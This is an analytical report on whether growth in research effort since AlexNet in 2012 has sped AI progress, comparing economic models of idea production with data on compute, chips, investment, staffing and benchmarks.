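# The deep learning boom since 2012 as a test of whether more research effort brings AGI sooner

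## The question, the terms and what each view predicts

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which networks of simple computing units, stacked in many layers, learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers have built such neural networks since the 1950s, but the method's present dominance dates from 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network that people now call AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. As they reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images. The runner-up did so for 26.2%. (The contest's organisers, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*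 (2014), put the 2012 figure at 16.4%, because they count only entries that used the contest's own training images.)

The rest of the field switched within about two years. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, according to the organisers. By then nearly every entry used deep learning, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history for the Computer History Museum, that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. Since then the people, papers, money and computing power that go into AI have grown roughly exponentially.

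AI forecasts depend a good deal on whether the extra research effort sped up progress. If advances come in proportion to effort, the years since 2012 contain far more progress, and far more chances of a decisive breakthrough, than the decades before them. If the rate of advance doesn't depend on effort, those years are much like any others.

AlexNet's history gives some support to both readings. Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house, in runs of five or six days. The core training method, backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. In 2017 he and his two co-authors wrote that deep networks had failed in the intervening years because there was too little labelled data and computing power. Both eventually came from outside their field, the data from a Stanford project to collect pictures of everyday things and the computing power from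 chips that Nvidia had designed for 3D graphics. In their original paper they predicted better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". On the other hand, Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network, and several of its design choices were real ideas. One of them, a simpler rule for when a unit switches on, made training several times faster. So even this small project combined labour, computing power, data and the passing of time, and the boom that followed combined them on a much larger scale.

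### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, defines it in roughly this way and forecasts its arrival by treating the history of AI as a series of attempts that have so far failed. A *trial* is the unit of time or effort that such a forecast counts as one chance of reaching AGI. A *time-indexed prior* is a starting probability for AGI that counts each calendar year as a trial. An *effort-indexed prior* is a starting probability that counts each given increase in researcher-years or computing power as a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) sets that increase at 1%, either in total researcher-years to date or in the largest amount of computation yet used to develop an AI system. The choice of prior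 matters in a boom, because a year in which that largest amount of computation triples counts as about 110 trials under an effort-indexed prior based on computation, but only one under a time-indexed prior.

*Research effort* is the combined input to AI research from people, experimental compute and, recently, AI systems that do research. *Experimental compute* is the computing power a lab uses to try out ideas, and *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a given model.

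On the output side, *algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a lab with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. The distinction will matter because a lab can improve a model without any new ideas by paying for a longer training run.

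Two scales measure what models can do. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

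An *elasticity* measures how strongly an output responds to an input. It is the percentage by which the output rises when the input grows by 1%. The most important elasticity in this report is the *return to research*, the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one percent more research effort. If the return is 1, doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency, and if it is 0.5, doubling effort eventually raises efficiency by about 40%.

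### Three views and one equation

Economists have argued since at least the 1990s about how research turns into progress, and three of their answers carry over to AI.

On the *fixed-rate view*, each researcher makes discoveries at a constant rate, and each discovery raises efficiency by the same percentage. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the growth rate of efficiency. Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth has this form.

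On the *harder-ideas view*, people find the easy ideas first, so each further percent of improvement takes more work than the one before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats this as the most obvious reason why research has become less productive in one field after another. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work, by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and others, on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the pattern probably holds for AI research too, but it is unclear whether the decline in productivity has already begun or whether automated research will raise productivity first.

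On the *calendar view*, technology improves at a steady rate however much anyone spends. This might hold over the range of effort seen so far if the rate is set by something AI researchers do not control, such as the falling price of chips, or by steps that hiring more people cannot speed up. It would presumably fail if there were no researchers at all.

One equation, which Jones introduced in 1995 for the whole economy, covers all three:

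dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ describes what extra effort buys at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the discoveries; below 1, researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. (A constant in front of the right-hand side sets the units. It is left out to keep the algebra short.)

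Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = R^λ · A^(−β)

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that the three views correspond to different values of the two exponents. In the fixed-rate view, β = 0 and λ = 1, so the growth rate is proportional to R. In the harder-ideas view, both exponents are positive, so more effort speeds progress up and past progress slows it down. In the calendar view, both exponents are zero, so R and A drop out and the growth rate is constant.

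What the harder-ideas view implies for steady growth takes two more lines. Take logarithms of the last equation and differentiate with respect to time. If g_R is the growth rate of effort, the result is

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A

The first term is the push from growing effort and the second is the drag from ideas getting harder. Suppose efficiency is growing slowly. Then the push wins and progress speeds up. Suppose it is growing very fast. Then ideas get harder faster than effort can make up for it, and progress slows down. Either way the pace settles where the two terms cancel:

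g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

So steady growth in research effort produces steady growth in efficiency, at λ/β times the rate. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, and on such a steady path it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow by about a factor of three a year, which gives a return of roughly 1.

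The formula contains the growth rate of effort, not its level, so on the harder-ideas view a large but constant workforce cannot sustain exponential progress. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and the workforce stops growing when efficiency is tripling every year. One year later efficiency is growing by a factor of 1.7 a year, and after ten years by a factor of 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same point about a fixed population of automated researchers.

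*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that for technology as a whole to advance ten times faster, the number of researchers would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, ten times its normal rate, to hold the new pace. The jump has to exceed tenfold because the calculation uses a λ of about 0.75, which means part of the added effort is wasted.

### What happens when effort slows down

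The views' predictions differ most clearly when the growth of effort changes. Suppose that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year, and that effort then starts to grow by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

On the fixed-rate view, the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers. If that number grows by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 3, progress still accelerates, but its pace also grows by 1.7 a year instead of 3. On the harder-ideas view, the pace depends on the growth rate of effort. In logarithms, growth of 1.7 times a year is about half of growth of 3 times a year (0.53 against 1.10), so progress eventually slows to about half its former speed. A tenfold gain in efficiency that used to take about two years then takes more than four. On the calendar view, the pace doesn't change.

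Each entry in the table is the factor by which efficiency is growing per year at that moment in the example. The harder-ideas row sets both λ and β to 1.

| View | At the break | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate | 3 | 6.5 | 24 | 220 | no limit |
| Harder-ideas | 3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Calendar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The fixed-rate row reaches absurd values within a few years. Under a strict version of the view, progress would have become explosive long ago, because effort that triples every year would turn one tripling of efficiency into three triplings the next year and nine the year after. Progress can still depend on the number of researchers, but only if λ is small. At λ = 0.1, for instance, tripling effort raises the growth rate by only 12%.

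In the harder-ideas row, progress slows gradually. At the moment of the break, neither the number of researchers nor the difficulty of the next idea has changed, so the pace is the same as before. It then falls over several years, and how long that takes depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. If both are 0.5, the return to research is still 1 and the final pace is still 1.7 times a year, but three years after the break efficiency is still growing at 2.0 times a year. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are so rough that a slowdown of that size could easily go undetected for a while. A year or two of steady progress after a cut in the growth of effort would therefore be weak evidence for the calendar view.

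### Why steady growth hides the answer

Before the break in that example, the harder-ideas view and the calendar view both predicted that efficiency would triple every year, and they would have kept agreeing for as long as effort kept tripling. Efficiency follows the same straight line on a logarithmic chart if the return to research is 1 and effort triples each year, if the return is 0.5 and effort grows ninefold each year, or if efficiency triples each year regardless of effort. No amount of data from a period of steady growth can distinguish these cases.

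Researchers studying industrial technology faced this problem decades ago. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, holds that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, which is the calendar view. The harder-ideas view closely resembles Wright's law, because if λ = 1, the Jones equation implies that efficiency grows in proportion to a fixed power of cumulative research effort once the effect of early conditions has faded.

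Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) set out the equivalence between Wright's law and Moore's law in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and tested it on 51 products and technologies. Under Wright's law, the yearly change in the logarithm of cost is a coefficient ω multiplied by the yearly change in the logarithm of experience. If experience grows at the same rate r every year, this becomes Moore's law with a constant yearly improvement of ωr. When they made forecasts from past dates, the two laws did about equally well. An earlier comparison by Alberth (2008) had found experience far superior to a time trend, but Lafond and colleagues think similar accuracy is to be expected, because cumulative production follows a fairly smooth exponential in most of their data. Their formula for the forecast error shows that the effect of experience can be estimated more precisely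 when its growth has fluctuated more in the past.

The best example of such fluctuation is American military production in the Second World War, which rose steeply and then fell. Production therefore did not simply follow time, and the needs of the war, not falling prices, drove orders. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used a very large collection of wartime production data to separate the effect of experience from that of time. According to a summary from INET Oxford, the economics institute where the work took place, growing experience and a plain time trend each account for roughly half of the fall in costs. Neither view alone explains this result, and a similar mixture in AI would not be surprising.

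One can also compare fields or labs whose effort grew at different rates over the same years. Some evidence from such comparisons favours the calendar view. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites work by Christopher Magee and colleagues, who found that technologies kept improving exponentially even where patent counts did not grow exponentially. But patents are a doubtful measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues observe that patent counts can jump when the law changes, and that researchers use them to measure output as often as input. If effort is measured badly, it can seem to have no effect on progress even when its true effect is large.

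Erdil and colleagues consider this a general problem. They argue that any serious measure of research effort should at least fit the data better than assuming λ is zero, but they often found no measure that did so significantly. This does not support the calendar view, because a short, smooth series will fail the test whatever the true value of λ is.

Controlled experiments are the remaining option. An experimenter can train models with old and new algorithms on the same compute and see how much of the gain remains. A lab could also randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute its research teams get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. They propose cheaper substitutes, such as using AI labour in place of human labour or asking research managers how much faster their research would go with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

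### Inputs that rose together

Even if one of these methods showed that progress depends on effort, it would not show which kind of effort matters, because the number of researchers, experimental compute and training compute have all grown at the same time.

Cunningham and colleagues need a single growth rate for research effort, so they average the growth rates of the separate inputs, weighted by how much labs spend on each. They reason that a lab that spends sensibly will shift money between inputs until an extra dollar buys the same progress everywhere, at which point each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They put the growth of both researchers and experimental compute at roughly a factor of three a year. Because the two rates are equal, the weights don't affect the average. This makes the total easier to estimate, but it also means that the history provides almost no evidence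 about the weights.

The weights matter once the inputs grow at different rates. Suppose the number of researchers keeps tripling every year while the growth of experimental compute drops to a factor of 1.3 a year. Research effort then grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year if compute accounts for two thirds of spending, and about 2.3 if it accounts for one third. The two assumptions fit the boom equally well but give different forecasts. The gap is wider still if people and compute cannot substitute for each other, because the slower input then limits growth.

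Leaving out an input has a similar effect. Comparing algorithmic efficiency with the number of researchers alone attributes to the researchers whatever the extra experiments contributed. The definition of the field also matters. In computer chess, for example, Erdil and colleagues note that one could count only the people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count tends to grow much faster, because it starts from almost nothing. Faster growth in effort for the same progress means a lower estimated return, so the answer can depend on a choice that can't be settled from the data.

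The Jones equation describes algorithmic efficiency, but a model's capability depends on both efficiency and training compute. A lab that triples its spending on training will release better models even if its researchers have learned nothing new, and a chart would still show capability rising with the number of researchers.

### Money that followed success

In the Jones equation, effort causes progress, but in AI progress clearly also attracts effort. After the 2012 result, Google bought the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up. The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport* reports that the major internet companies competed for the few people who knew the methods, with Hinton going to Google, Yann LeCun to Facebook and Andrew Ng to Baidu, and that Google paid £400 million for the London start-up DeepMind. The Economist's *Million-dollar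 babies* (2016) reports that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015 as they raced to expand in AI, four times as much as in 2010.

Economists call this reverse causation, and Lafond and colleagues name it as a weakness of their own method, because if lower prices lead people to buy more, falling costs will cause production to rise as well as the other way round. Suppose the calendar view is true, so that AI efficiency triples every year no matter what anyone does, and investors respond by raising research budgets in proportion. Effort then triples every year too. An analyst who divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort will report a return to research of 1, although the researchers contribute nothing. If budgets grew only with the square root of efficiency, the same analyst would report a return of 2, which is even further from the true value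 of zero.

Checking whether effort or progress rose first does not show which caused the other. It could if investors only reacted to results, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI labs' budgets depend largely on expectations rather than present revenue. Investors who correctly foresee progress will put money in ahead of it, and the spending will then seem to have caused progress that was coming anyway. Better models now also add to research effort directly, because AI systems do some of the research themselves.

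The wartime study avoided this problem because military need, rather than the price of the goods, set the level of production. An equivalent for AI would be an event that changed a lab's staff or supply of chips for reasons unrelated to how well its research was going. The start of the boom doesn't meet that standard, because AlexNet's success set off much of the increase in effort. Comparing the years before and after 2012 therefore partly measures how investors respond to a breakthrough.

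## How much people, papers, money and computing power grew

The boom is a poor natural experiment, but the growth rate of effort did change during it, and any test of the three views needs such a change. The change is clearest in training compute. All the inputs grew, at rates from about 7% a year for AI papers to fivefold a year for the largest training runs, but many of the detailed data series start only in 2022 or later.

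### Training compute and the break around 2010

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) cites a survey of milestone models, meaning models that advanced the state of the art when they appeared. The compute used to train these models doubled about every 18 months between 1952 and 2010, and about every six months between 2010 and 2022. Annual growth therefore rose from a factor of about 1.6 to about 4.

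This break is more useful for comparing the three views than the steady trend on either side of it, because a steady trend fits all three however long it lasts. In the 12 years after 2010, training compute doubled 24 times, which would have taken 36 years at the old pace. If progress follows compute, those 12 years hold as much of it as 36 years of earlier AI research, whereas on the calendar view they hold 12 years' worth. On the harder-ideas view, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would climb towards three times its old value, provided that research effort rose in step with training compute. A difference that large should be visible even in rough data, if comparable measures of progress exist on both sides of the break.

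Training compute grew faster after 2010 mainly because of bigger budgets, longer runs and the switch to graphics chips, not because chips improved faster. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that computing power per dollar doubled roughly every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. Before 2010 training compute grew only slightly faster than that, so spending on the largest runs rose by perhaps 10% or 15% a year. After 2010 cheaper chips still supplied a factor of about 1.4 a year, and other sources supplied the remaining factor of 2.8. This is a problem for the most plausible version of the calendar view, in which falling chip prices determine how fast AI advances. Chip prices kept falling at about the old rate, so if capability did speed up after 2010, something other than chip prices was responsible.

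Most of the growth in computing power used to train frontier models still comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the cost of training a frontier model rises by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch finds for training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and one quarter from better chips.

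The survey also found that from late 2015 some developers built models that used 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the prevailing trend. Compute for these very large models then doubled only every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. The annual growth rate after 2010 therefore depends on which models an analyst counts, but the total increase is very large either way. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimates that training AlexNet in 2012 emitted 0.01 tons of carbon dioxide. Its estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 72,816 tons, even though leading chips were by then about ten times as energy-efficient as those of a decade earlier.

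### Whether the trend has held since 2024

The computing power used to train frontier AI models has probably kept growing, but the evidence is now limited. Epoch AI's dashboard shows it growing by a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest estimated training run to date using Epoch AI's data, and the line was still rising exponentially in August 2026.

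However, a single growth rate for the whole period since 2020 can hide a recent slowdown. If compute had grown fivefold a year for four years and then threefold a year for two, average growth would be 4.2-fold a year, still inside the confidence interval.

Estimates of training compute have also become less reliable. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from the hardware and how long the developer used it, or from the model's architecture and training data. When neither method is possible, it sometimes infers compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Estimates made this way can't help to show whether capability followed compute, because they were inferred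 from capability. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

Data centre sizes and run lengths suggest that training compute could have grown almost fivefold a year. The record size for an AI data centre, as tracked by Epoch AI, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. A lab that used the whole of the largest site for one run, and lengthened its runs at the usual rate, would therefore increase its training compute 4.6-fold a year. But Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and on current trends labs will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). After that, only more or better chips can keep the trend going.

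### Chips

The supply of chips also grew fast, but its growth has slowed. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, puts total AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the main chip of the early chatbot boom.) In the same report's quarterly totals, third-quarter capacity was 0.19 million in 2022, 1.04 million in 2023, 4.98 million in 2024 and 16.54 million in 2025, so annual growth fell from 5.5 times to 4.8 and then 3.3.

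Part of this slowdown comes from how the chips were counted. The count starts with chips sold in 2022 and leaves out those that companies already owned, so the early totals are too low and the early growth rates too high. Coverage of Amazon, AMD and Huawei starts only in 2024, which also inflates that year's growth. Sales figures are not affected by the missing older chips, and they also show a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate may have fallen further, but Epoch AI does not find that change statistically significant and thinks a lull between chip generations could explain it. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

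The computing power used in the largest training runs can't grow faster than the world's total capacity for long. If the biggest run grows fivefold a year and total capacity 2.6-fold, that run's share of the total nearly doubles every year. Training compute was already growing faster than the machines it runs on before the current slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading systems grew only 2.5-fold a year, with 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times the performance per chip.

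Chip capacity is also a very loose measure of research. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It estimates from OpenAI's disclosures about electric power that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. OpenAI uses part of that to serve its customers. Training compute is a loose measure too, because it tracks experimental compute only if labs keep splitting their chips between experiments and final training runs in the same proportions.

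### Money

Investment in AI companies rose slowly at first. The Economist's figures on technology giants' deals, which quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, imply growth by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Investment later grew much faster, at least for the leading labs. By late 2023 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and OpenAI $11 billion, according to The Information. By the summer of 2025 the frontier companies in Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* had together raised about $100 billion in equity and debt. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that the capital some of these companies receive is tripling every year. Because funding arrives in a few very large rounds, the growth rate for any short period depends heavily on the dates chosen.

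The biggest sums come from the large technology companies' capital spending, most of which now pays for data centres and their equipment. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' total for 2025 at about $410 billion. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. If they all spend that much, the total will be about 1.8 times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that such spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which works out at a similar rate of about 1.6 times a year.

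Individual labs' spending on compute has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It puts the growth at a factor of 4 a year for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. These sums cover answering users' requests as well as research, so a lab's compute spending will rise steeply if its products succeed, even if it runs no more experiments than before.

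### People

Estimates usually put staff growth at the leading labs at two- to threefold a year. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found growth in this range at Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024, using headcounts from the business data company PitchBook. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI for the same range from 2023 to 2025.

During 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770, The Information reported. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have roughly 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). OpenAI's staff therefore grew about 2.2-fold a year from February 2023 to March 2026.

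Estimates of staff growth vary by source. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff grew by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at Google DeepMind. Counts from media reports give figures closer to 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. Since the end of 2023, market-research firms, which don't publish their methods, have put OpenAI's staff at about twice the number reported in the media. Even good reports are hard to date, and Epoch AI warns that their figures may be several months old when published.

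Total staff is also a poor guide to the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google don't appear in the DeepMind count. This would not affect growth rates if the share of researchers stayed the same, as Whitfill and Wu assume, but the share has probably fallen recently. Epoch AI found that the rise in the labs' job postings was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. If a lab's staff grows 2.5-fold a year while the share of researchers falls from 60% to 40% over two years, its research staff grows only about twofold a year.

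The field as a whole surely grew more slowly than its most successful labs. When a researcher moves from Google or a university to Anthropic, Anthropic's headcount rises but the world's number of researchers stays the same. Many researchers have left universities, and Stanford HAI counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. DeepMind also grew more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic, and because it still had more staff than either in 2025, it lowers the average growth rate for the frontier labs combined.

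The number of researchers was a reasonable measure of research labour until about 2024, but it no longer is, because it leaves out AI coding agents. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the agents that OpenAI's researchers use, at the prices OpenAI charges the public, has recently doubled roughly every month. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. No lab publishes figures that would let outsiders include agents in the total.

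### Papers and patents

The number of papers has grown the slowest of these measures. In Douglas and Verstyuk's long series, the number of AI papers and patents doubles about every ten years, which is 7% a year. Since 2012, patents have doubled every two and a half to three years, but the growth in papers has not sped up in the same way. Stanford HAI reports that AI publications kept growing in 2025, with China ahead in both volume and citations.

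Paper counts, by which the boom has hardly started, probably don't measure research effort well. Douglas and Verstyuk treat papers as an output of research, but an analyst measuring the work that went into the field may use the same counts as an input. Anyone who did both would find that output rises exactly in proportion to effort, because the two are the same numbers. Papers also miss more and more of the work at the frontier. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, 80 were released without their training code. Attendance at AI conferences is also an unreliable measure, because venue size, travel rules and online access can change the total without any change in the amount of research.

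### How far the series disagree

The table converts each series to an annual growth factor. Only training compute and papers cover both sides of the break around 2010.

| Input | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | long run | 1.07 | Douglas and Verstyuk |
| AI patents | since 2012 | about 1.3 | Douglas and Verstyuk |
| Staff, Google DeepMind | recent years | 1.4 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
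| Staff, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2022–2025 | 2 to 3 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Capital raised, some frontier labs | recent years | about 3 | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| Capital spending, large technology companies | 2023–2025 | about 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending, four largest spenders | 2025–2026 | up to 1.8 | Tom's Hardware and Fortune |
| Compute spending, OpenAI and Anthropic | since 2023 | 3 and 4 | Epoch AI |
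| Total AI chip capacity | 2022–2025 | 3.3 | Stanford HAI |
| Total AI chip capacity | year to late 2026 | 2.6 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, milestone models | 1952–2010 | 1.6 | Douglas and Verstyuk |
| Training compute, milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4 | Douglas and Verstyuk |
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 | Epoch AI |

Small differences in these annual growth factors become very large over a decade. In ten years, a total growing at the rate for papers doubles. At DeepMind's rate it grows 29-fold, at a factor of 2.5 a year about 9,500-fold, and at a factor of 5 a year nearly 10 million-fold.

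The choice of measure for research effort therefore matters more than any refinement of the model. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, dividing that growth by the growth of chip capacity from 2022 to 2025 gives a return to research of 0.9. Using DeepMind's headcount instead gives 3.3, and using papers gives 16. The last figure is absurd, and the other two would lead to different forecasts. The average of staff and experimental compute that Cunningham and colleagues use seems the best choice for the labs since 2022, but nobody has the data to calculate it for 2012.

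### Labels, newcomers and salaries

Even an accurate count of people or dollars can mislead about effort. Since 2012, the label "AI researcher" has widened to include many people who would once have called themselves statisticians, linguists or software engineers, some of whom work on much the same problems as before. Douglas and Verstyuk avoid this relabelling by counting computing occupations instead, but their count includes a great many people who do no AI research.

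A subtler problem is that newcomers may get less done than experienced staff. In an organisation that grows 2.5-fold a year and loses nobody, 60% of the staff arrived within the past year. If a newcomer does half the work of an experienced colleague, the effective workforce is 70% of the headcount. With steady growth, the proportion of newcomers stays the same, so this discount doesn't affect the growth rate. It matters when growth suddenly speeds up, as it did at the start of the boom. If a field goes from growing 10% a year to growing 2.5-fold, newcomers go from 9% of the workforce to 60%, and the headcount overstates the increase in effort by a little over a third. The error doesn't build up if growth then stays steady.

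A lasting difference in talent between early and later researchers would compound as the workforce grew. If the pioneers of deep learning were unusually able, and each doubling of the workforce lowered average productivity by 10%, headcount growth of 2.5 times a year would amount to growth of about 2.2 times in effective labour. But later recruits may be better, since high pay now attracts strong people from physics, mathematics and finance. Outsiders can't settle this, because labs don't publish staff numbers by seniority. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as alike. An estimate of λ based on raw headcounts already includes any decline in average productivity, so discounting the newcomers as well would count it twice.

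Rising salaries are the usual reason to distrust spending figures. If a lab's wage bill triples while pay rises by 20%, it has only 2.5 times as much labour. Pay is also hard to measure. For the years without company accounts, Whitfill and Wu estimated it from job advertisements and salary websites, assuming that salary makes up 40% of total compensation. If stock awards have become a bigger part of pay, their figures understate how fast pay rose.

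Falling chip prices have the opposite effect, and they matter more at a frontier lab. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of effort as the growth of spending minus the growth of input prices, and they cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model goes on researchers' salaries. For example, a lab might spend a third of its budget on staff and the rest on compute. If its budget triples each year while pay rises by 20% and a dollar buys 49% more computing, its research effort grows about 3.7-fold. Growth in spending therefore overstates growth in effort where most of the money goes on salaries, as it presumably did in university departments in 2012, and understates it where most goes on chips. No ready-made price index accounts for the shift from salaries to chips.

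## How fast capability rose per calendar year

Capability has no natural unit, unlike inputs, which can be counted in dollars, people or arithmetic operations. The same record of progress can therefore look steady, explosive or nearly finished, depending on how an analyst measures it.

Progress on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, looks different depending on whether it is measured by accuracy or by error rate. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that later model. Accuracy rose by at least 78 points in the first step and only 10 in the second, so by that measure progress seems to have nearly stopped. But the error rate fell at least 7.5-fold in the first step, from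 over 90% to 12%, and sixfold in the second, from 12% to 2%, so progress seems to have kept most of its pace. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 only 12.5 points apart, a little less than the frontier's usual gain in a year.

A time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, that doubles every seven months grows by more minutes each year than the year before, but it makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Whether capability rose in proportion to effort therefore depends on the scale used.

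The Jones equation describes the percentage growth of algorithmic efficiency, so the most useful output scale for comparing the three views of research is one that rises by about the same amount with each tenfold gain in efficiency. The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon are both reasonable candidates, although neither follows from the definition of efficiency.

### Benchmarks from 2012 to 2020

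The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 6.7% in 2014 to 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017, the contest's last year. Accuracy rose by 12 points from 2010 to 2012, by 10 points from 2012 to 2014, and by only one point from 2015 to 2017. The error rate fell by factors of 1.7, 2.4 and 1.6 over the same periods, which looks like fairly steady progress with a burst in the middle. A trained person got about 5% of the images wrong, so by 2015 the contest had little room left to measure further progress.

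Models passed human baselines faster on language tests. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks from 2018, they did so in a little over a year. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor released in 2019, they did so in early 2021.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) notes that tests saturate more and more quickly, and that test-makers often pick questions because current models get them wrong. Scores on such a test start near zero by design, so the steep climb that follows partly reflects how its makers chose the questions.

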